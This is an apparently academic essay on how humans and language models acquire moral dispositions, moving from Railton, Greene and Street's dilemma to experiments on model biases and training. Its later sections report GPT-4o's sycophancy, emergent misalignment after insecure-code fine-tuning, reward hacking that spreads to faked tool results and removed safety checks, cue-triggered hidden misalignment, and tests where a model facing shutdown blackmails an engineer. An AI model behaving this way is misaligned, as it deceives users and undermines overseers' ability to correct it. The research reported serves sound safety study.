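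Experience can correct judgments like these without help from a moral theory, but the judgments don't settle whether Jim should shoot if the captain is honest. Skill at reading people also doesn't make someone good. Greene's prosecutor, for example, uses the jurors' prejudices to convict an innocent man.

Railton goes further and sets standards for moral evaluation itself. He lists six criteria that he thinks many competing moral theories share. Moral evaluation should be impartial, general and consistent. It should not depend on special authority, and it should guide how people think and act. It should also be directly concerned with harm and benefit to everyone affected. Railton thinks scientists accept the first five criteria too. For example, two biologists can disagree about a theory and still agree that the evidence has to be open to both of them.

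Researchers can use these criteria to study whether children's evaluations become more impartial or more responsive to harm, without first deciding whether utilitarianism is true. The criteria also rule out some intuitions. For example, a juror is neither impartial nor consistent if she feels certain that a black defendant is guilty on evidence that would leave her doubting a white defendant's guilt.

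The six criteria can't settle Footbridge, though. The rules "never kill a person who hasn't agreed to it" and "save as many people as possible" can both be applied to everybody alike and meet all six criteria, but they give opposite answers about whether to push. The criteria also don't determine whose harm counts. A farmer might be impartial between people and give no weight to harm to his chickens. A believer who thinks scripture settles what is wrong would reject the criterion about authority.

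Railton therefore doesn't have to choose a complete moral theory, but he does rely on moral premises, and an evaluation that meets all six of his criteria can still be wrong.

### Checking feelings with other feelings

The circle may be less damaging than it seems, because people also have to use perception to check perception. *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* defends the view that emotions are the basis of moral knowledge, just as perception is the basis of knowledge about the physical world. The philosopher András Szigeti objects that people sometimes rightly overrule their emotions. A woman on a roller coaster may fear falling even though she knows her harness is secure. If she can dismiss her fear, Szigeti argues, emotion can't be the final authority on value.

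The reply is that people sometimes reject what they see, too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone can correct the mistake with a ruler, but she has to use her eyes to read the ruler. Similarly, a person can correct one feeling with beliefs based on other feelings. Railton finds a related point in Hume, who thought even logical reasoning depends on mental habits that people have to trust before they can test them.

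This is a good answer to anyone who demands that moral intuitions be supported by something wholly unlike an intuition, though it doesn't show that they are as trustworthy as eyesight. Nearly everyone who measures the two lines gets the same answer, including people who expected a different one. But two people from communities with opposite views about sex or punishment could each consult all their feelings carefully and still disagree.

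The philosopher James Hutton argues that people with unreliable emotions can still form reliable moral beliefs if they learn to notice warning signs, such as a bad mood, discomfort with their own anger, or other people's reactions. Suppose that 60 of a man's 100 moral feelings are right, and that he notices warning signs with 30 of the 40 wrong ones and 5 of the right ones. If he bases no beliefs on those 35, he is left with 55 right feelings and 10 wrong ones, so about 85% of the beliefs he does form are right, up from 60% if he had trusted every feeling.

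Hutton makes this claim only about people who are already moderately virtuous. The restriction matters because a man whose whole town shares his prejudice will see no disapproving faces and may feel comfortable with his anger.

### What moral truth would have to be like

A person's judgment of an act tracks the truth only if it depends on whatever makes the act right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about what that is, and learning is much better suited to tracking it on some views than on others.

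The case for trusting learned moral intuitions fits best with the realist view that moral truths are facts about people's welfare. Suppose a landlord leaves a family without heating all winter and the children fall ill. The neighbours see this, feel sorry for the family, and judge that he has wronged them. On this view, the harm that makes his conduct wrong also causes the neighbours to judge it wrong. *Moral explanation and moral objectivity* (Railton, 1998) suggests how moral properties could help to explain people's values and beliefs in general. But the neighbours can learn only from harm they know about, so they may buy shirts from a factory that treats its workers just as badly and never feel uneasy.

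A non-naturalist thinks that wrongness is a property distinct from harm and from any other natural fact. On most versions of this view, wrongness has no effects of its own, so it can't produce a prediction error. A child who makes a playmate scream can learn from the scream, but not from the wrongness of causing it. She would need some other way to find out that causing pain is wrong, perhaps rational reflection. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that correct moral intuitions are truths that people can know without relying on experience, somewhat like mathematical truths.

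Allman and Woodward reply that if this were so, brain damage that impairs emotion but spares mathematical reasoning should leave moral intuitions unchanged, but it alters them. Kamm could answer that such patients misunderstand the cases. Someone who can't imagine humiliation may fail to see what an act involves, even if she could reason well about it once she understood.

Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people value, or would value after making their attitudes coherent. On this view, intuitions don't have to match facts that are independent of what people value. They help determine what is morally true, and a person tests an intuition by asking whether it fits with the rest of what she cares about. This makes it much easier to explain how people can know moral truths. But it also implies that a man with cruel but perfectly coherent values may be making no mistake, unless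 the constructivist can show that everyone is committed to some value he lacks.

### Street's dilemma

The constructivist philosopher Sharon Street published a well-known argument against moral realism in 2006. She starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, parents who cared about their children had more surviving descendants than parents who didn't. She then asks how this influence relates to the moral truths realists believe in, which are supposed to hold regardless of what anyone values.

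If evolution's influence on moral beliefs has no relation to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led people to the truth. If there is a relation, the realist has to explain it, perhaps by saying that ancestors who recognized moral truths survived more often. Street replies that biologists have a simpler explanation. Caring for children helped people pass on their genes, and would have done so whether or not there was any moral truth about children.

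Railton thinks people learn their intuitions during their own lives, so his view may seem to escape this dilemma. It does help against the claim that particular intuitions are relics of the Stone Age. Attitudes towards gay people, for example, changed within decades, far too fast for natural selection to explain. Railton also finds it striking that people accept impartial standards at all, since natural selection should favour concern for oneself and one's relatives.

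However, learning needs something to count as reward or punishment, and evolution probably explains much of why we find pain unpleasant, approval pleasant and a crying child hard to ignore. Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it can't detect. No matter how good the rat is at learning, it will keep eating the poison because the food is still rewarding. Similarly, if what humans find rewarding has no connection with moral truth, better learning won't create that connection.

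The challenge doesn't have to be about evolution, either. Street pointed out that any sufficiently strong influence on people's values could raise a similar problem if scientists can explain that influence without mentioning moral truths. Such "debunking arguments" target beliefs with dubious evolutionary, cultural or psychological origins, according to the abstract of a 2021 article listed on PhilPeople. Intuitions that a girl learned from her friends' laughter have a cultural origin, so they could still be open to this challenge.

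Realists about welfare have the best reply, which is that learning from other people's suffering isn't a coincidental route to moral truth if suffering is part of what makes acts wrong. Street answers that realists rely on their existing values when they decide that welfare is what matters, and that evolution has influenced those values too. But without some idea of what the moral truth is, it is hard to judge how likely evolution was to lead people to it. If suffering is bad, then animals that evolved to hate their own pain, and later learned to feel one another's, were quite likely to discover that it is. Much of the dispute is about whether people may rely on their conviction that suffering is bad while they are asking where that conviction came from.

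## What moral dispositions do language models acquire in training?

People's conviction that suffering is bad probably comes partly from their own suffering. Like people, large language models, the artificial neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can quickly make a moral judgment about almost any case, but they learn mostly from text.

Railton's 2017 paper cites research on many-layered neural networks as a plausible picture of how a brain could use failed expectations to build abstract models of what it perceives. *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) describes intuition as something like common sense, a large body of understanding that people build up from experience without organizing it into rules. Networks that recognize images or translate languages have something similar, since they handle new cases well although nobody gave them rules.

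### Learning ethics like a language

Railton asks how a machine could become sensitive to ethical concerns, by which he means reliably noticing what matters ethically in a situation and responding appropriately. He doubts that engineers could do this by programming in principles, because philosophers disagree about the principles and applying any of them takes judgment. For example, a rule against harming people doesn't settle whether it harms a widow to tell her what her husband really thought of her.

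Railton suggests that machines could learn ethics much as infants learn language, by trying to predict what happens next. To predict what her father will do, a girl has to work out what he wants, believes and feels, and she needs the same information to judge how to treat him. Railton would also give machines some starting dispositions, such as curiosity and a readiness to trust others until experience gives a reason not to. The machines would then learn by working with people on shared tasks.

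He doesn't think the machines would need feelings. A translation program can turn "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" into "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" without feeling nostalgia. Similarly, a program could infer that a remark would humiliate someone, and count this against making the remark, without feeling anything.

But learning to predict people only teaches a program to make the inference, and it could use that skill as badly as Greene's prosecutor did. Railton argues that ethical sensitivity may be hard to separate from general intelligence, and points out that people with psychopathy also tend to have poor attention and impulse control. He concedes that some manipulative people are intelligent and successful, but replies that exploiting a community is different from building one. That may be true of what communities need, but it doesn't show that every highly capable system would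 give weight to other people's interests.

### Text first, then feedback

Developers usually train a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, the network goes through an enormous amount of text and predicts each next word. Training adjusts its internal numbers to reduce a penalty:

penalty = −log(probability the network gave to the word that came next)

Suppose a story says, "She read her brother's diary, and he felt betrayed." If the network gives "betrayed" a probability of 10%, the penalty is 2.3. If training raises this probability to 20%, the penalty falls to 1.6.

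Learning to predict text is statistical learning, like that of the infants who learned which syllables go together, except that the network can use the whole preceding passage rather than just the last syllable. Nobody has to tell it which acts are wrong. People often praise, blame and apologize in writing, so a network that predicts their writing well will learn many regularities in how they talk about right and wrong, including how some people defend slavery.

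In the second stage, developers train the network on feedback. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and another network learns to predict their preferences and turn them into scores. The chatbot then produces new answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely:

change to the network = learning rate × (score received − score expected) × adjustment that makes the answer more likely

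The part in brackets is a prediction error. Suppose a user asks whether to report a friend who cheats on his taxes, and the expected score is 0.5. A careful answer that discusses both sides scores 0.8, so training makes similar answers more likely. It makes answers like a bare "report him", which scores 0.3, less likely.

Learning from ratings is more like learning from approval than from distress. When Lena mocked her classmate's stutter, she heard her friends laugh but also saw the boy's distress. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer usually doesn't find out whether the user reported his friend, or what happened to the friend afterwards. The rater may be another language model. A chatbot learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it doesn't grow up being hurt, comforted and scolded.

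### Model-free training can produce a planner

The feedback formula contains no model of the world. It makes high-scoring answers more likely without calculating their consequences. One might conclude that a chatbot responds by habit, with a stored response for each situation.

A trained network need not work the same way as the method used to train it. A driving examiner might tell learners only whether they passed or failed, but the most reliable way to pass on unfamiliar streets is to understand traffic. Users rarely describe exactly the same situation to a language model twice, so a network that only stored responses would often lack a suitable one. Training may therefore favour networks that represent the situation and predict what would happen.

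Railton argues that because the physical and social world has a lot of structure, a learner under pressure to predict it efficiently will tend to develop internal models of that structure. He also cites the "Good Regulator Theorem" from control theory, which holds that an ideal regulator of a system has to use a model of it, though no chatbot is an ideal regulator. These are reasons to expect trained networks to contain models of the world, but they don't show that any particular network does.

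Researchers can give a chatbot a rough equivalent of the devaluation test by changing what a response leads to. Passing would show that the chatbot isn't just repeating a habitual response, but it wouldn't prove that the chatbot plans.

### Does the answer follow the outcome?

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, ran a test of this kind with 218 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car, and it lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend who knows how to put it down is waiting for your decision. Will you have your friend do it? In the second version, your friend is about to put the deer down. Will you stop your friend? Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version but lets it die quickly in the second.

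A model that answers "no" both times has favoured doing nothing, even though the two answers lead to opposite outcomes. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias. The table gives results for six of the 13 models they tested.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Favoured the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
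| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 (large version) | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 (small version) | 49% | 5% | 46% |

Apart from the small Llama, these models mostly adjusted their answers to the outcome. Lee and colleagues also chose dilemmas likely to produce omission bias, keeping only those on which simulated philosophers from different traditions disagreed. For five of the models, including Claude, Grok and GLM, the average rate of omission bias was 17% on these dilemmas and about 8% on a random sample from the full set.

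Answering "no" to both questions isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone might be unwilling to ask a friend to kill a deer but think it isn't her place to stop a friend who has decided to. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes a similar point about cognitive biases in general, which often help people.

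Another problem with the design is that doing nothing always means answering "no", so a model that favours the word "no" will appear to favour inaction.

### A preference for the word "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found signs of both preferences. These are the same researchers who taught people to rely more or less on moral rules by controlling the outcomes of those people's choices. According to 404 Media, they tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5.

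In their first study, Cheung and colleagues compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. But when breaking a moral rule would bring a better outcome, the models were more biased towards inaction. In a second study, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, unlike the human participants. Cheung and colleagues found both biases again with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

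*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar preference for "no" in another set of older models. When researchers replaced neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no", the number of English answers equivalent to "no" rose by between 31% and 203%.

Newer models have such preferences too, but not always the same ones. Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, over 1.35 million trials (*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, 2026). Some questions asked whether the model approved of an act, and others asked whether it opposed the act. Huang also changed the order of the options and sometimes labelled them A and B.

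In the usual comparison, a model scores −1 if it always answers "no" and +1 if it always answers "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with extended reasoning turned off. Of this, −0.70 came from favouring the word "no" and −0.21 from favouring whichever option came last. With neutral labels, it showed no clear tendency to reject what the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased in the usual comparison (−0.08), but with neutral labels it tended to give the affirmative verdict (+0.42), whether that meant approving of the act or opposing it.

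These preferences can depend heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "no" to almost everything in one of Huang's conditions, but answered "no" to both versions of Lee and colleagues' dilemmas only 18% of the time.

Huang found that models' positions were steadier when they rated the same options on numerical scales than when they answered yes or no. The ratings varied fairly little with the wording or the scale, and they mostly matched the decisions that models gave in their own words (a median correlation of 0.87). So these models seem to have fairly consistent moral leanings, which a single yes-or-no question can hide. However, 19 of the 20 dilemmas came word for word from earlier studies, so the models may have seen them in training, and their leanings could be less consistent on new cases.

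### Which stage of training is responsible?

Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only been pretrained, one had been trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, had been trained further on data from psychology experiments. PsyPost reports that the chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and answering "no", while the other two did not. Maier attributes the biases to developers training the model towards what they and their users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

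The result for the pretrained version is weak evidence by itself. A network that has only learned to continue text may answer erratically, and random answers wouldn't show a consistent bias. Centaur is a better comparison because, like the chatbot, it had further training. If it answered sensibly but without the biases, the cause is probably what developers rewarded in the chatbot rather than further training in general. Raters may prefer cautious answers because bad advice to act looks worse than bad advice not to act. But this evidence comes from one family of models, and Lee and colleagues didn't examine the stages of training.

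Pretraining could still contribute, because people have an omission bias too and presumably express it in writing. A chatbot might learn a mild version from text and then a stronger one from feedback.

Models reproduce other human patterns. In *A moral Turing test*, two old GPT-3.5 models showed the same difference humans do between "personal" dilemmas like Footbridge and "impersonal" ones like Switch. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. The proprietary models and the larger open ones came fairly close to human preferences, such as saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer, but updates did not reliably bring models closer.

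The GPT-3.5 models had never shoved anyone or been punished for it, so they can't have learned to reject pushing that way. But many people have written about Footbridge, and a model can learn what they say without learning it the way they did. The models' rejection of pushing therefore doesn't count against Cushman's theory of how people learn to reject it.

### Reasons before and after the answer

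People often find reasons for a moral judgment after making it. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that something similar can happen in language models. They tried four prompts on eight models, which on average had answered "no" to both versions of a dilemma 30% of the time:

| What the prompt asked for | "No" to both |
|---|---|
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% |
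| Give a tentative answer, argue for the opposite, then answer | 40% |
| Give a tentative answer, imagine the reverse situation, then answer | 57% |

Reasoning before answering reduced the bias on average, while giving a tentative answer first increased it. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already favoured inaction may use its reasoning to rationalize that choice. But the prompts also differed in other ways. A model that has just considered the reverse of a situation might get confused about which question to answer, as a person easily could.

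The reasoning prompts show that producing reasons first can change an answer, but not that the stated reason caused the change. Lee and colleagues looked at cases where a model had answered "no" to both versions and then tried again with step-by-step reasoning. The models used language about principles or duties in 61% of the cases where they came to favour a consistent outcome, but also in 62% of the cases where they switched to answering "yes" to both and in 45% of those where they didn't change. Stating a principle first made the small Llama much worse, raising its rate of answering "no" to both from 49% to 90%.

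Huang found that asking models to reason changed the influence of wording and option order on their answers but generally didn't remove it. If a model opposes an act partly because "oppose" was the last option, a purely moral explanation of its answer is incomplete.

A more direct test would change the fact given as the reason for a verdict, as Dahl and colleagues did in their interviews. If a model's response is that pushing the man is wrong because he is innocent, researchers could add that he set the trolley going and see whether the verdict changes. They could also change details that don't appear in the model's explanation, such as the order of the options, which shouldn't affect the verdict.

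### The right answer for the right reason

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says that current systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human" and recommends checking this by asking the best models about any moral problem. Doing so is a good way to judge whether their answers are impressive, but it reveals little about what produces them.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce appropriate answers, from moral competence, which requires that the answers be based on morally relevant considerations. Competence is hard to test partly because a model may reproduce what moral reasoning looks like in its training text without reasoning that way, which the paper calls the "facsimile problem." The paper proposes tests,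 including adversarial ones, but doesn't report how any model does on them. UAB, co-author May's university, reports that the team sees competence as the best evidence that a model will behave well across many situations.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveys 69 papers and finds that most tests check whether models agree with human verdicts on carefully chosen cases. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) adds that such cases usually highlight the morally important details. A model can therefore do well without being able to notice those details on its own, an ability Railton considered essential.

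Unfamiliar cases make it harder for a model to succeed by imitation. Suppose a story describes Switch in the usual words but mentions in passing that the five workers on the track died an hour ago. Anyone who understands the story will see that diverting the trolley would kill a man and save nobody. A model that has mainly learned what people say about trolleys might still recommend diverting it.

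## Do rewarded dispositions in language models carry over to new situations?

Suppose a teacher praises a boy each time he hands in a lost wallet. He might learn a narrow habit of handing in wallets, a broad trait such as honesty, or a value such as concern for people who have lost something. To find out which he learned, the teacher has to watch him in other situations. A boy with only the habit will keep the extra money when a cashier gives him too much change. He will also hand in a wallet even when he knows the man at the lost-property desk steals. A boy who cares about the owner will look for another way to return it.

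Researchers can test language models similarly, by training them on one task and watching what they do on others.

### Learning from a thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

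The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose an angry user asks whether to quit his job tonight. Agreeing with him scores 0.9 on user ratings and 0.3 on the main signal, while urging him to wait scores 0.4 and 0.8. If user ratings count for 20% of the reward and the main signal for the rest, urging him to wait earns more, 0.72 to 0.42. If user ratings count for 60%, agreeing earns more, 0.66 to 0.56.

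In Greene's terms, the users were bad trainers, because someone who likes an answer at first may later regret following it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before the release. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial had liked it. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the training, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem.

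A learner that seeks approval should behave this way, much like the people who posted more outrage when it earned them likes. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once. The case also provides little evidence about how far a disposition spreads, since people presumably rated conversations on many different topics.

### From insecure code to bad advice

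A clearer test is to train a model to misbehave on one narrow task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues did this by fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further on a smaller set of examples). In each example, a user asked for help with Python code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw (described in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*).

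The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as how to make a quick buck. About 20% of its answers were "misaligned", meaning harmful or malicious. They included praise for Nazis, lies and dangerous medical advice. When the researchers changed the questions to resemble coding tasks, the rate rose to 65%. They called this spread beyond coding "emergent misalignment". A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

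Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but users had given a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so learning to write insecure code was not enough to cause it. The researchers suggested that it mattered whether the assistant's behaviour could be explained without assuming bad intentions.

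Emergent misalignment varies between models and questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley and colleagues found it strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven.

The original experiment also didn't involve reward, because the model learned to imitate answers the researchers supplied. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether reward has the same effect. They first showed that training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, cars or several other subjects could also make it broadly misaligned. When asked for ways to make money fast, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

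Wang and colleagues then rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for incorrect answers in one subject. The model received only a score for each answer and saw no examples of bad answers to copy. It still became misaligned on other subjects, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training. They argue that a score carries too little information to teach a whole malicious character, so training probably drew on something already in the model.

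### A character from pretraining

Wang and colleagues looked for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, and checked which features became more active after training on bad answers. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech, especially quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

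The researchers attribute this to the many characters, including villains, that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Acting more like a villain is one way for a model to give more bad car advice, so training it to give that advice can make it act like a villain on other topics too, such as money. Some of the models rewarded for wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

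Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that the spread depends on what a model learned earlier. They could use a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on those questions afterward.

Wang and colleagues found the misalignment easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice lowered it to 0.5%.

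*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason to be cautious about quick recoveries. Its experiments also produced broad misalignment that seemed to vanish after a few good examples, but this depended largely on differences in answer length. When answer lengths were matched, models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. The paper also finds only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature. This doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' finding that changing one feature changes behaviour, but it makes that finding less likely to hold for every model and dataset.

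### Giving permission to cheat

Developers rarely mean to reward bad advice, but they may accidentally reward cheating. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. For example, a model asked to write a program might edit the tests so that a broken program passes.

Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. So the cheating had spread to other kinds of deception without making the model generally malicious.

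In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that rewarded behavior carried over more widely when they studied reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses to train its own models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other ways. Further safety training removed this misalignment from conversations that resembled ordinary chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model used tools to carry out tasks.

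Telling the model during training that the cheating was allowed reduced the spread by 75 to 90%. The researchers call this inoculation prompting. They think models learn from pretraining text that cheating goes with other bad behaviour, and that permission breaks this association. Similarly, a poker player can learn to bluff without becoming a liar, because everyone at the table has agreed to bluffing.

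OpenAI's August 2026 report on its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face is evidence that reward-seeking learned in training can affect real systems as well as artificial tests.

### When the misbehaviour comes back

Dubiński and colleagues suspected that some of these remedies only hide the misalignment. They trained models on insecure code, with harmless conversations either mixed in or added afterwards, and then asked the usual questions with and without a cue from the training data. The cue was an instruction to write the answer as Python text for the first three rows of the table, and a note saying the answer was for a class for the last row.

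| Training | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chats | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for legitimate reasons | near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing even a small share of harmless chats into the training data nearly removed misalignment from answers to ordinary questions, but it remained when the cue appeared. Training on harmless chats afterwards worked much better. The result in the last row weakens the original finding that a legitimate reason prevents misalignment from spreading, although GPT-4o showed almost no spread (0.3%).

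The cue can also be unrelated to code. In another experiment, GPT-4o learned from recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Inoculation prompting also left some misalignment. In one case, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the model later gave misaligned answers even when instructed only to be "maximally truth-seeking". These experiments mostly used answers written by another model, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues' models learned from their own answers and reasoned in writing. Both differences seem to reduce misalignment. For example, GPT-4.1's misalignment rate under the original instruction was 21.6% when it learned from another model's false answers to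 trivia questions and 11.6% when it learned from its own.

### Rewarding cooperation

If bad behaviour can spread this far, developers might hope good behaviour will too. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried to teach a small language model moral dispositions using rewards they wrote themselves rather than human ratings of its answers.

The model repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The instructions called the moves "action1" and "action2" and didn't name the game, so that the model couldn't just repeat what it had read about the game.

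One version of the model received a deontological reward, which was −3 whenever it defected against a player who had just cooperated and 0 otherwise. Another received a utilitarian reward:

reward = own points + other player's points

Both versions learned to play as their rewards encouraged. Tennant and colleagues then tested them on four other games with different payoffs, calling the moves "action3" and "action4". The deontological model almost never broke its rule. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly every time, even in a game where defecting sometimes gave the highest total payoff.

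The payoffs may explain this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always adds 2 points to the total, raising it from 4 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the other player defects. A model that always cooperates therefore earns the same reward as one that works out how to maximize the total, so neither gains an advantage, however long the training lasts. Tennant and colleagues likewise suggest that the model learned to favour cooperation itself, though they add that it may just have been unable to take the other player's last move into account.

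The trained models' behaviour changed when the meanings of "action1" and "action2" were swapped. This resembles the behaviour of a person who stays reluctant to press a blue button after hearing that the red one now causes the harm. Cooperation was also the lower-numbered action in both the training game and the main tests, so the utilitarian model might simply have preferred lower numbers. The deontological model had learned more than that, since it mostly defected against players who had just defected.

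*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the moral lesson had generalized. It proposes rewarding moral reasoning as well as the final choice.

### Teaching the reasons

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training, and thinks that explaining its reasons makes training more likely to produce good values. OpenAI's related method, deliberative alignment, teaches models written safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before answering.

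*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasons help, using fictional situations that give a model an incentive to do something seriously wrong. In one, the model reads company emails showing that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

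Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to these temptations 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations only lowered the rate to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much text.

They got the same improvement from a dataset 28 times smaller, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the AI gave thoughtful answers in line with the constitution. The AI never faced temptation itself in these conversations. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

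By contrast, training directly on situations like those in the test can produce something closer to a narrow habit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained this way.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

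These results don't show that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. The researchers got examples with better reasons by giving the model that wrote them extra instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for rules, which may have improved the answers in other ways. Anthropic was also testing its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out serious misbehaviour in other situations.

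The training may also have taught the model what kind of character Claude is. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a research-sabotage scenario had a different name. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when researchers asked what "Claude" thinks than when they asked what "you" think. A model that behaved well only under the name Claude would not seem to have made good behavior its own, just as a person who was honest only when people used her usual name would not seem to have made honesty her own.

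Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

### Does the theory of human learning predict this?

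Learning from prediction errors explains fairly well why the update made the model flatter users, since their approval rewarded agreement. It explains emergent misalignment less well if each learned value applies only to one action in one situation. In that case, raising the value of writing insecure code should not affect advice about money, just as teaching a rat to press a lever doesn't make it more likely to bite.

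Cushman's abstract descriptions of acts could help explain this spread. If training a model to write bad code raised the value of "mislead the user", the model might also give bad medical advice. But as with the pole in Footbridge, he could choose a description to fit whatever spread the researchers found. "Mislead the user" also doesn't easily explain why a model that learned to give bad advice about cars would suggest robbing a bank.

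Railton's explanation of Footbridge is a better comparison. He thinks people object to the push because of what it reveals about the person who could do it. Similarly, a malicious assistant would secretly give someone insecure code, so training that makes this more likely may also strengthen other malicious behaviour. But a helpful assistant would also supply insecure code if the user asked for it to teach a class. Railton was describing how people judge others, though, and training can change a network in this way without the network judging its own character.

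Nichols's size principle seems to predict that a learner given thousands of examples of bad behaviour, all involving code, will infer that the behaviour is limited to code. Broad misalignment suggests instead that models start with a strong expectation that different kinds of bad behaviour go together, or that training changes a general trait more easily than a narrow one. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others that found that fine-tuning produces the broad change by default.

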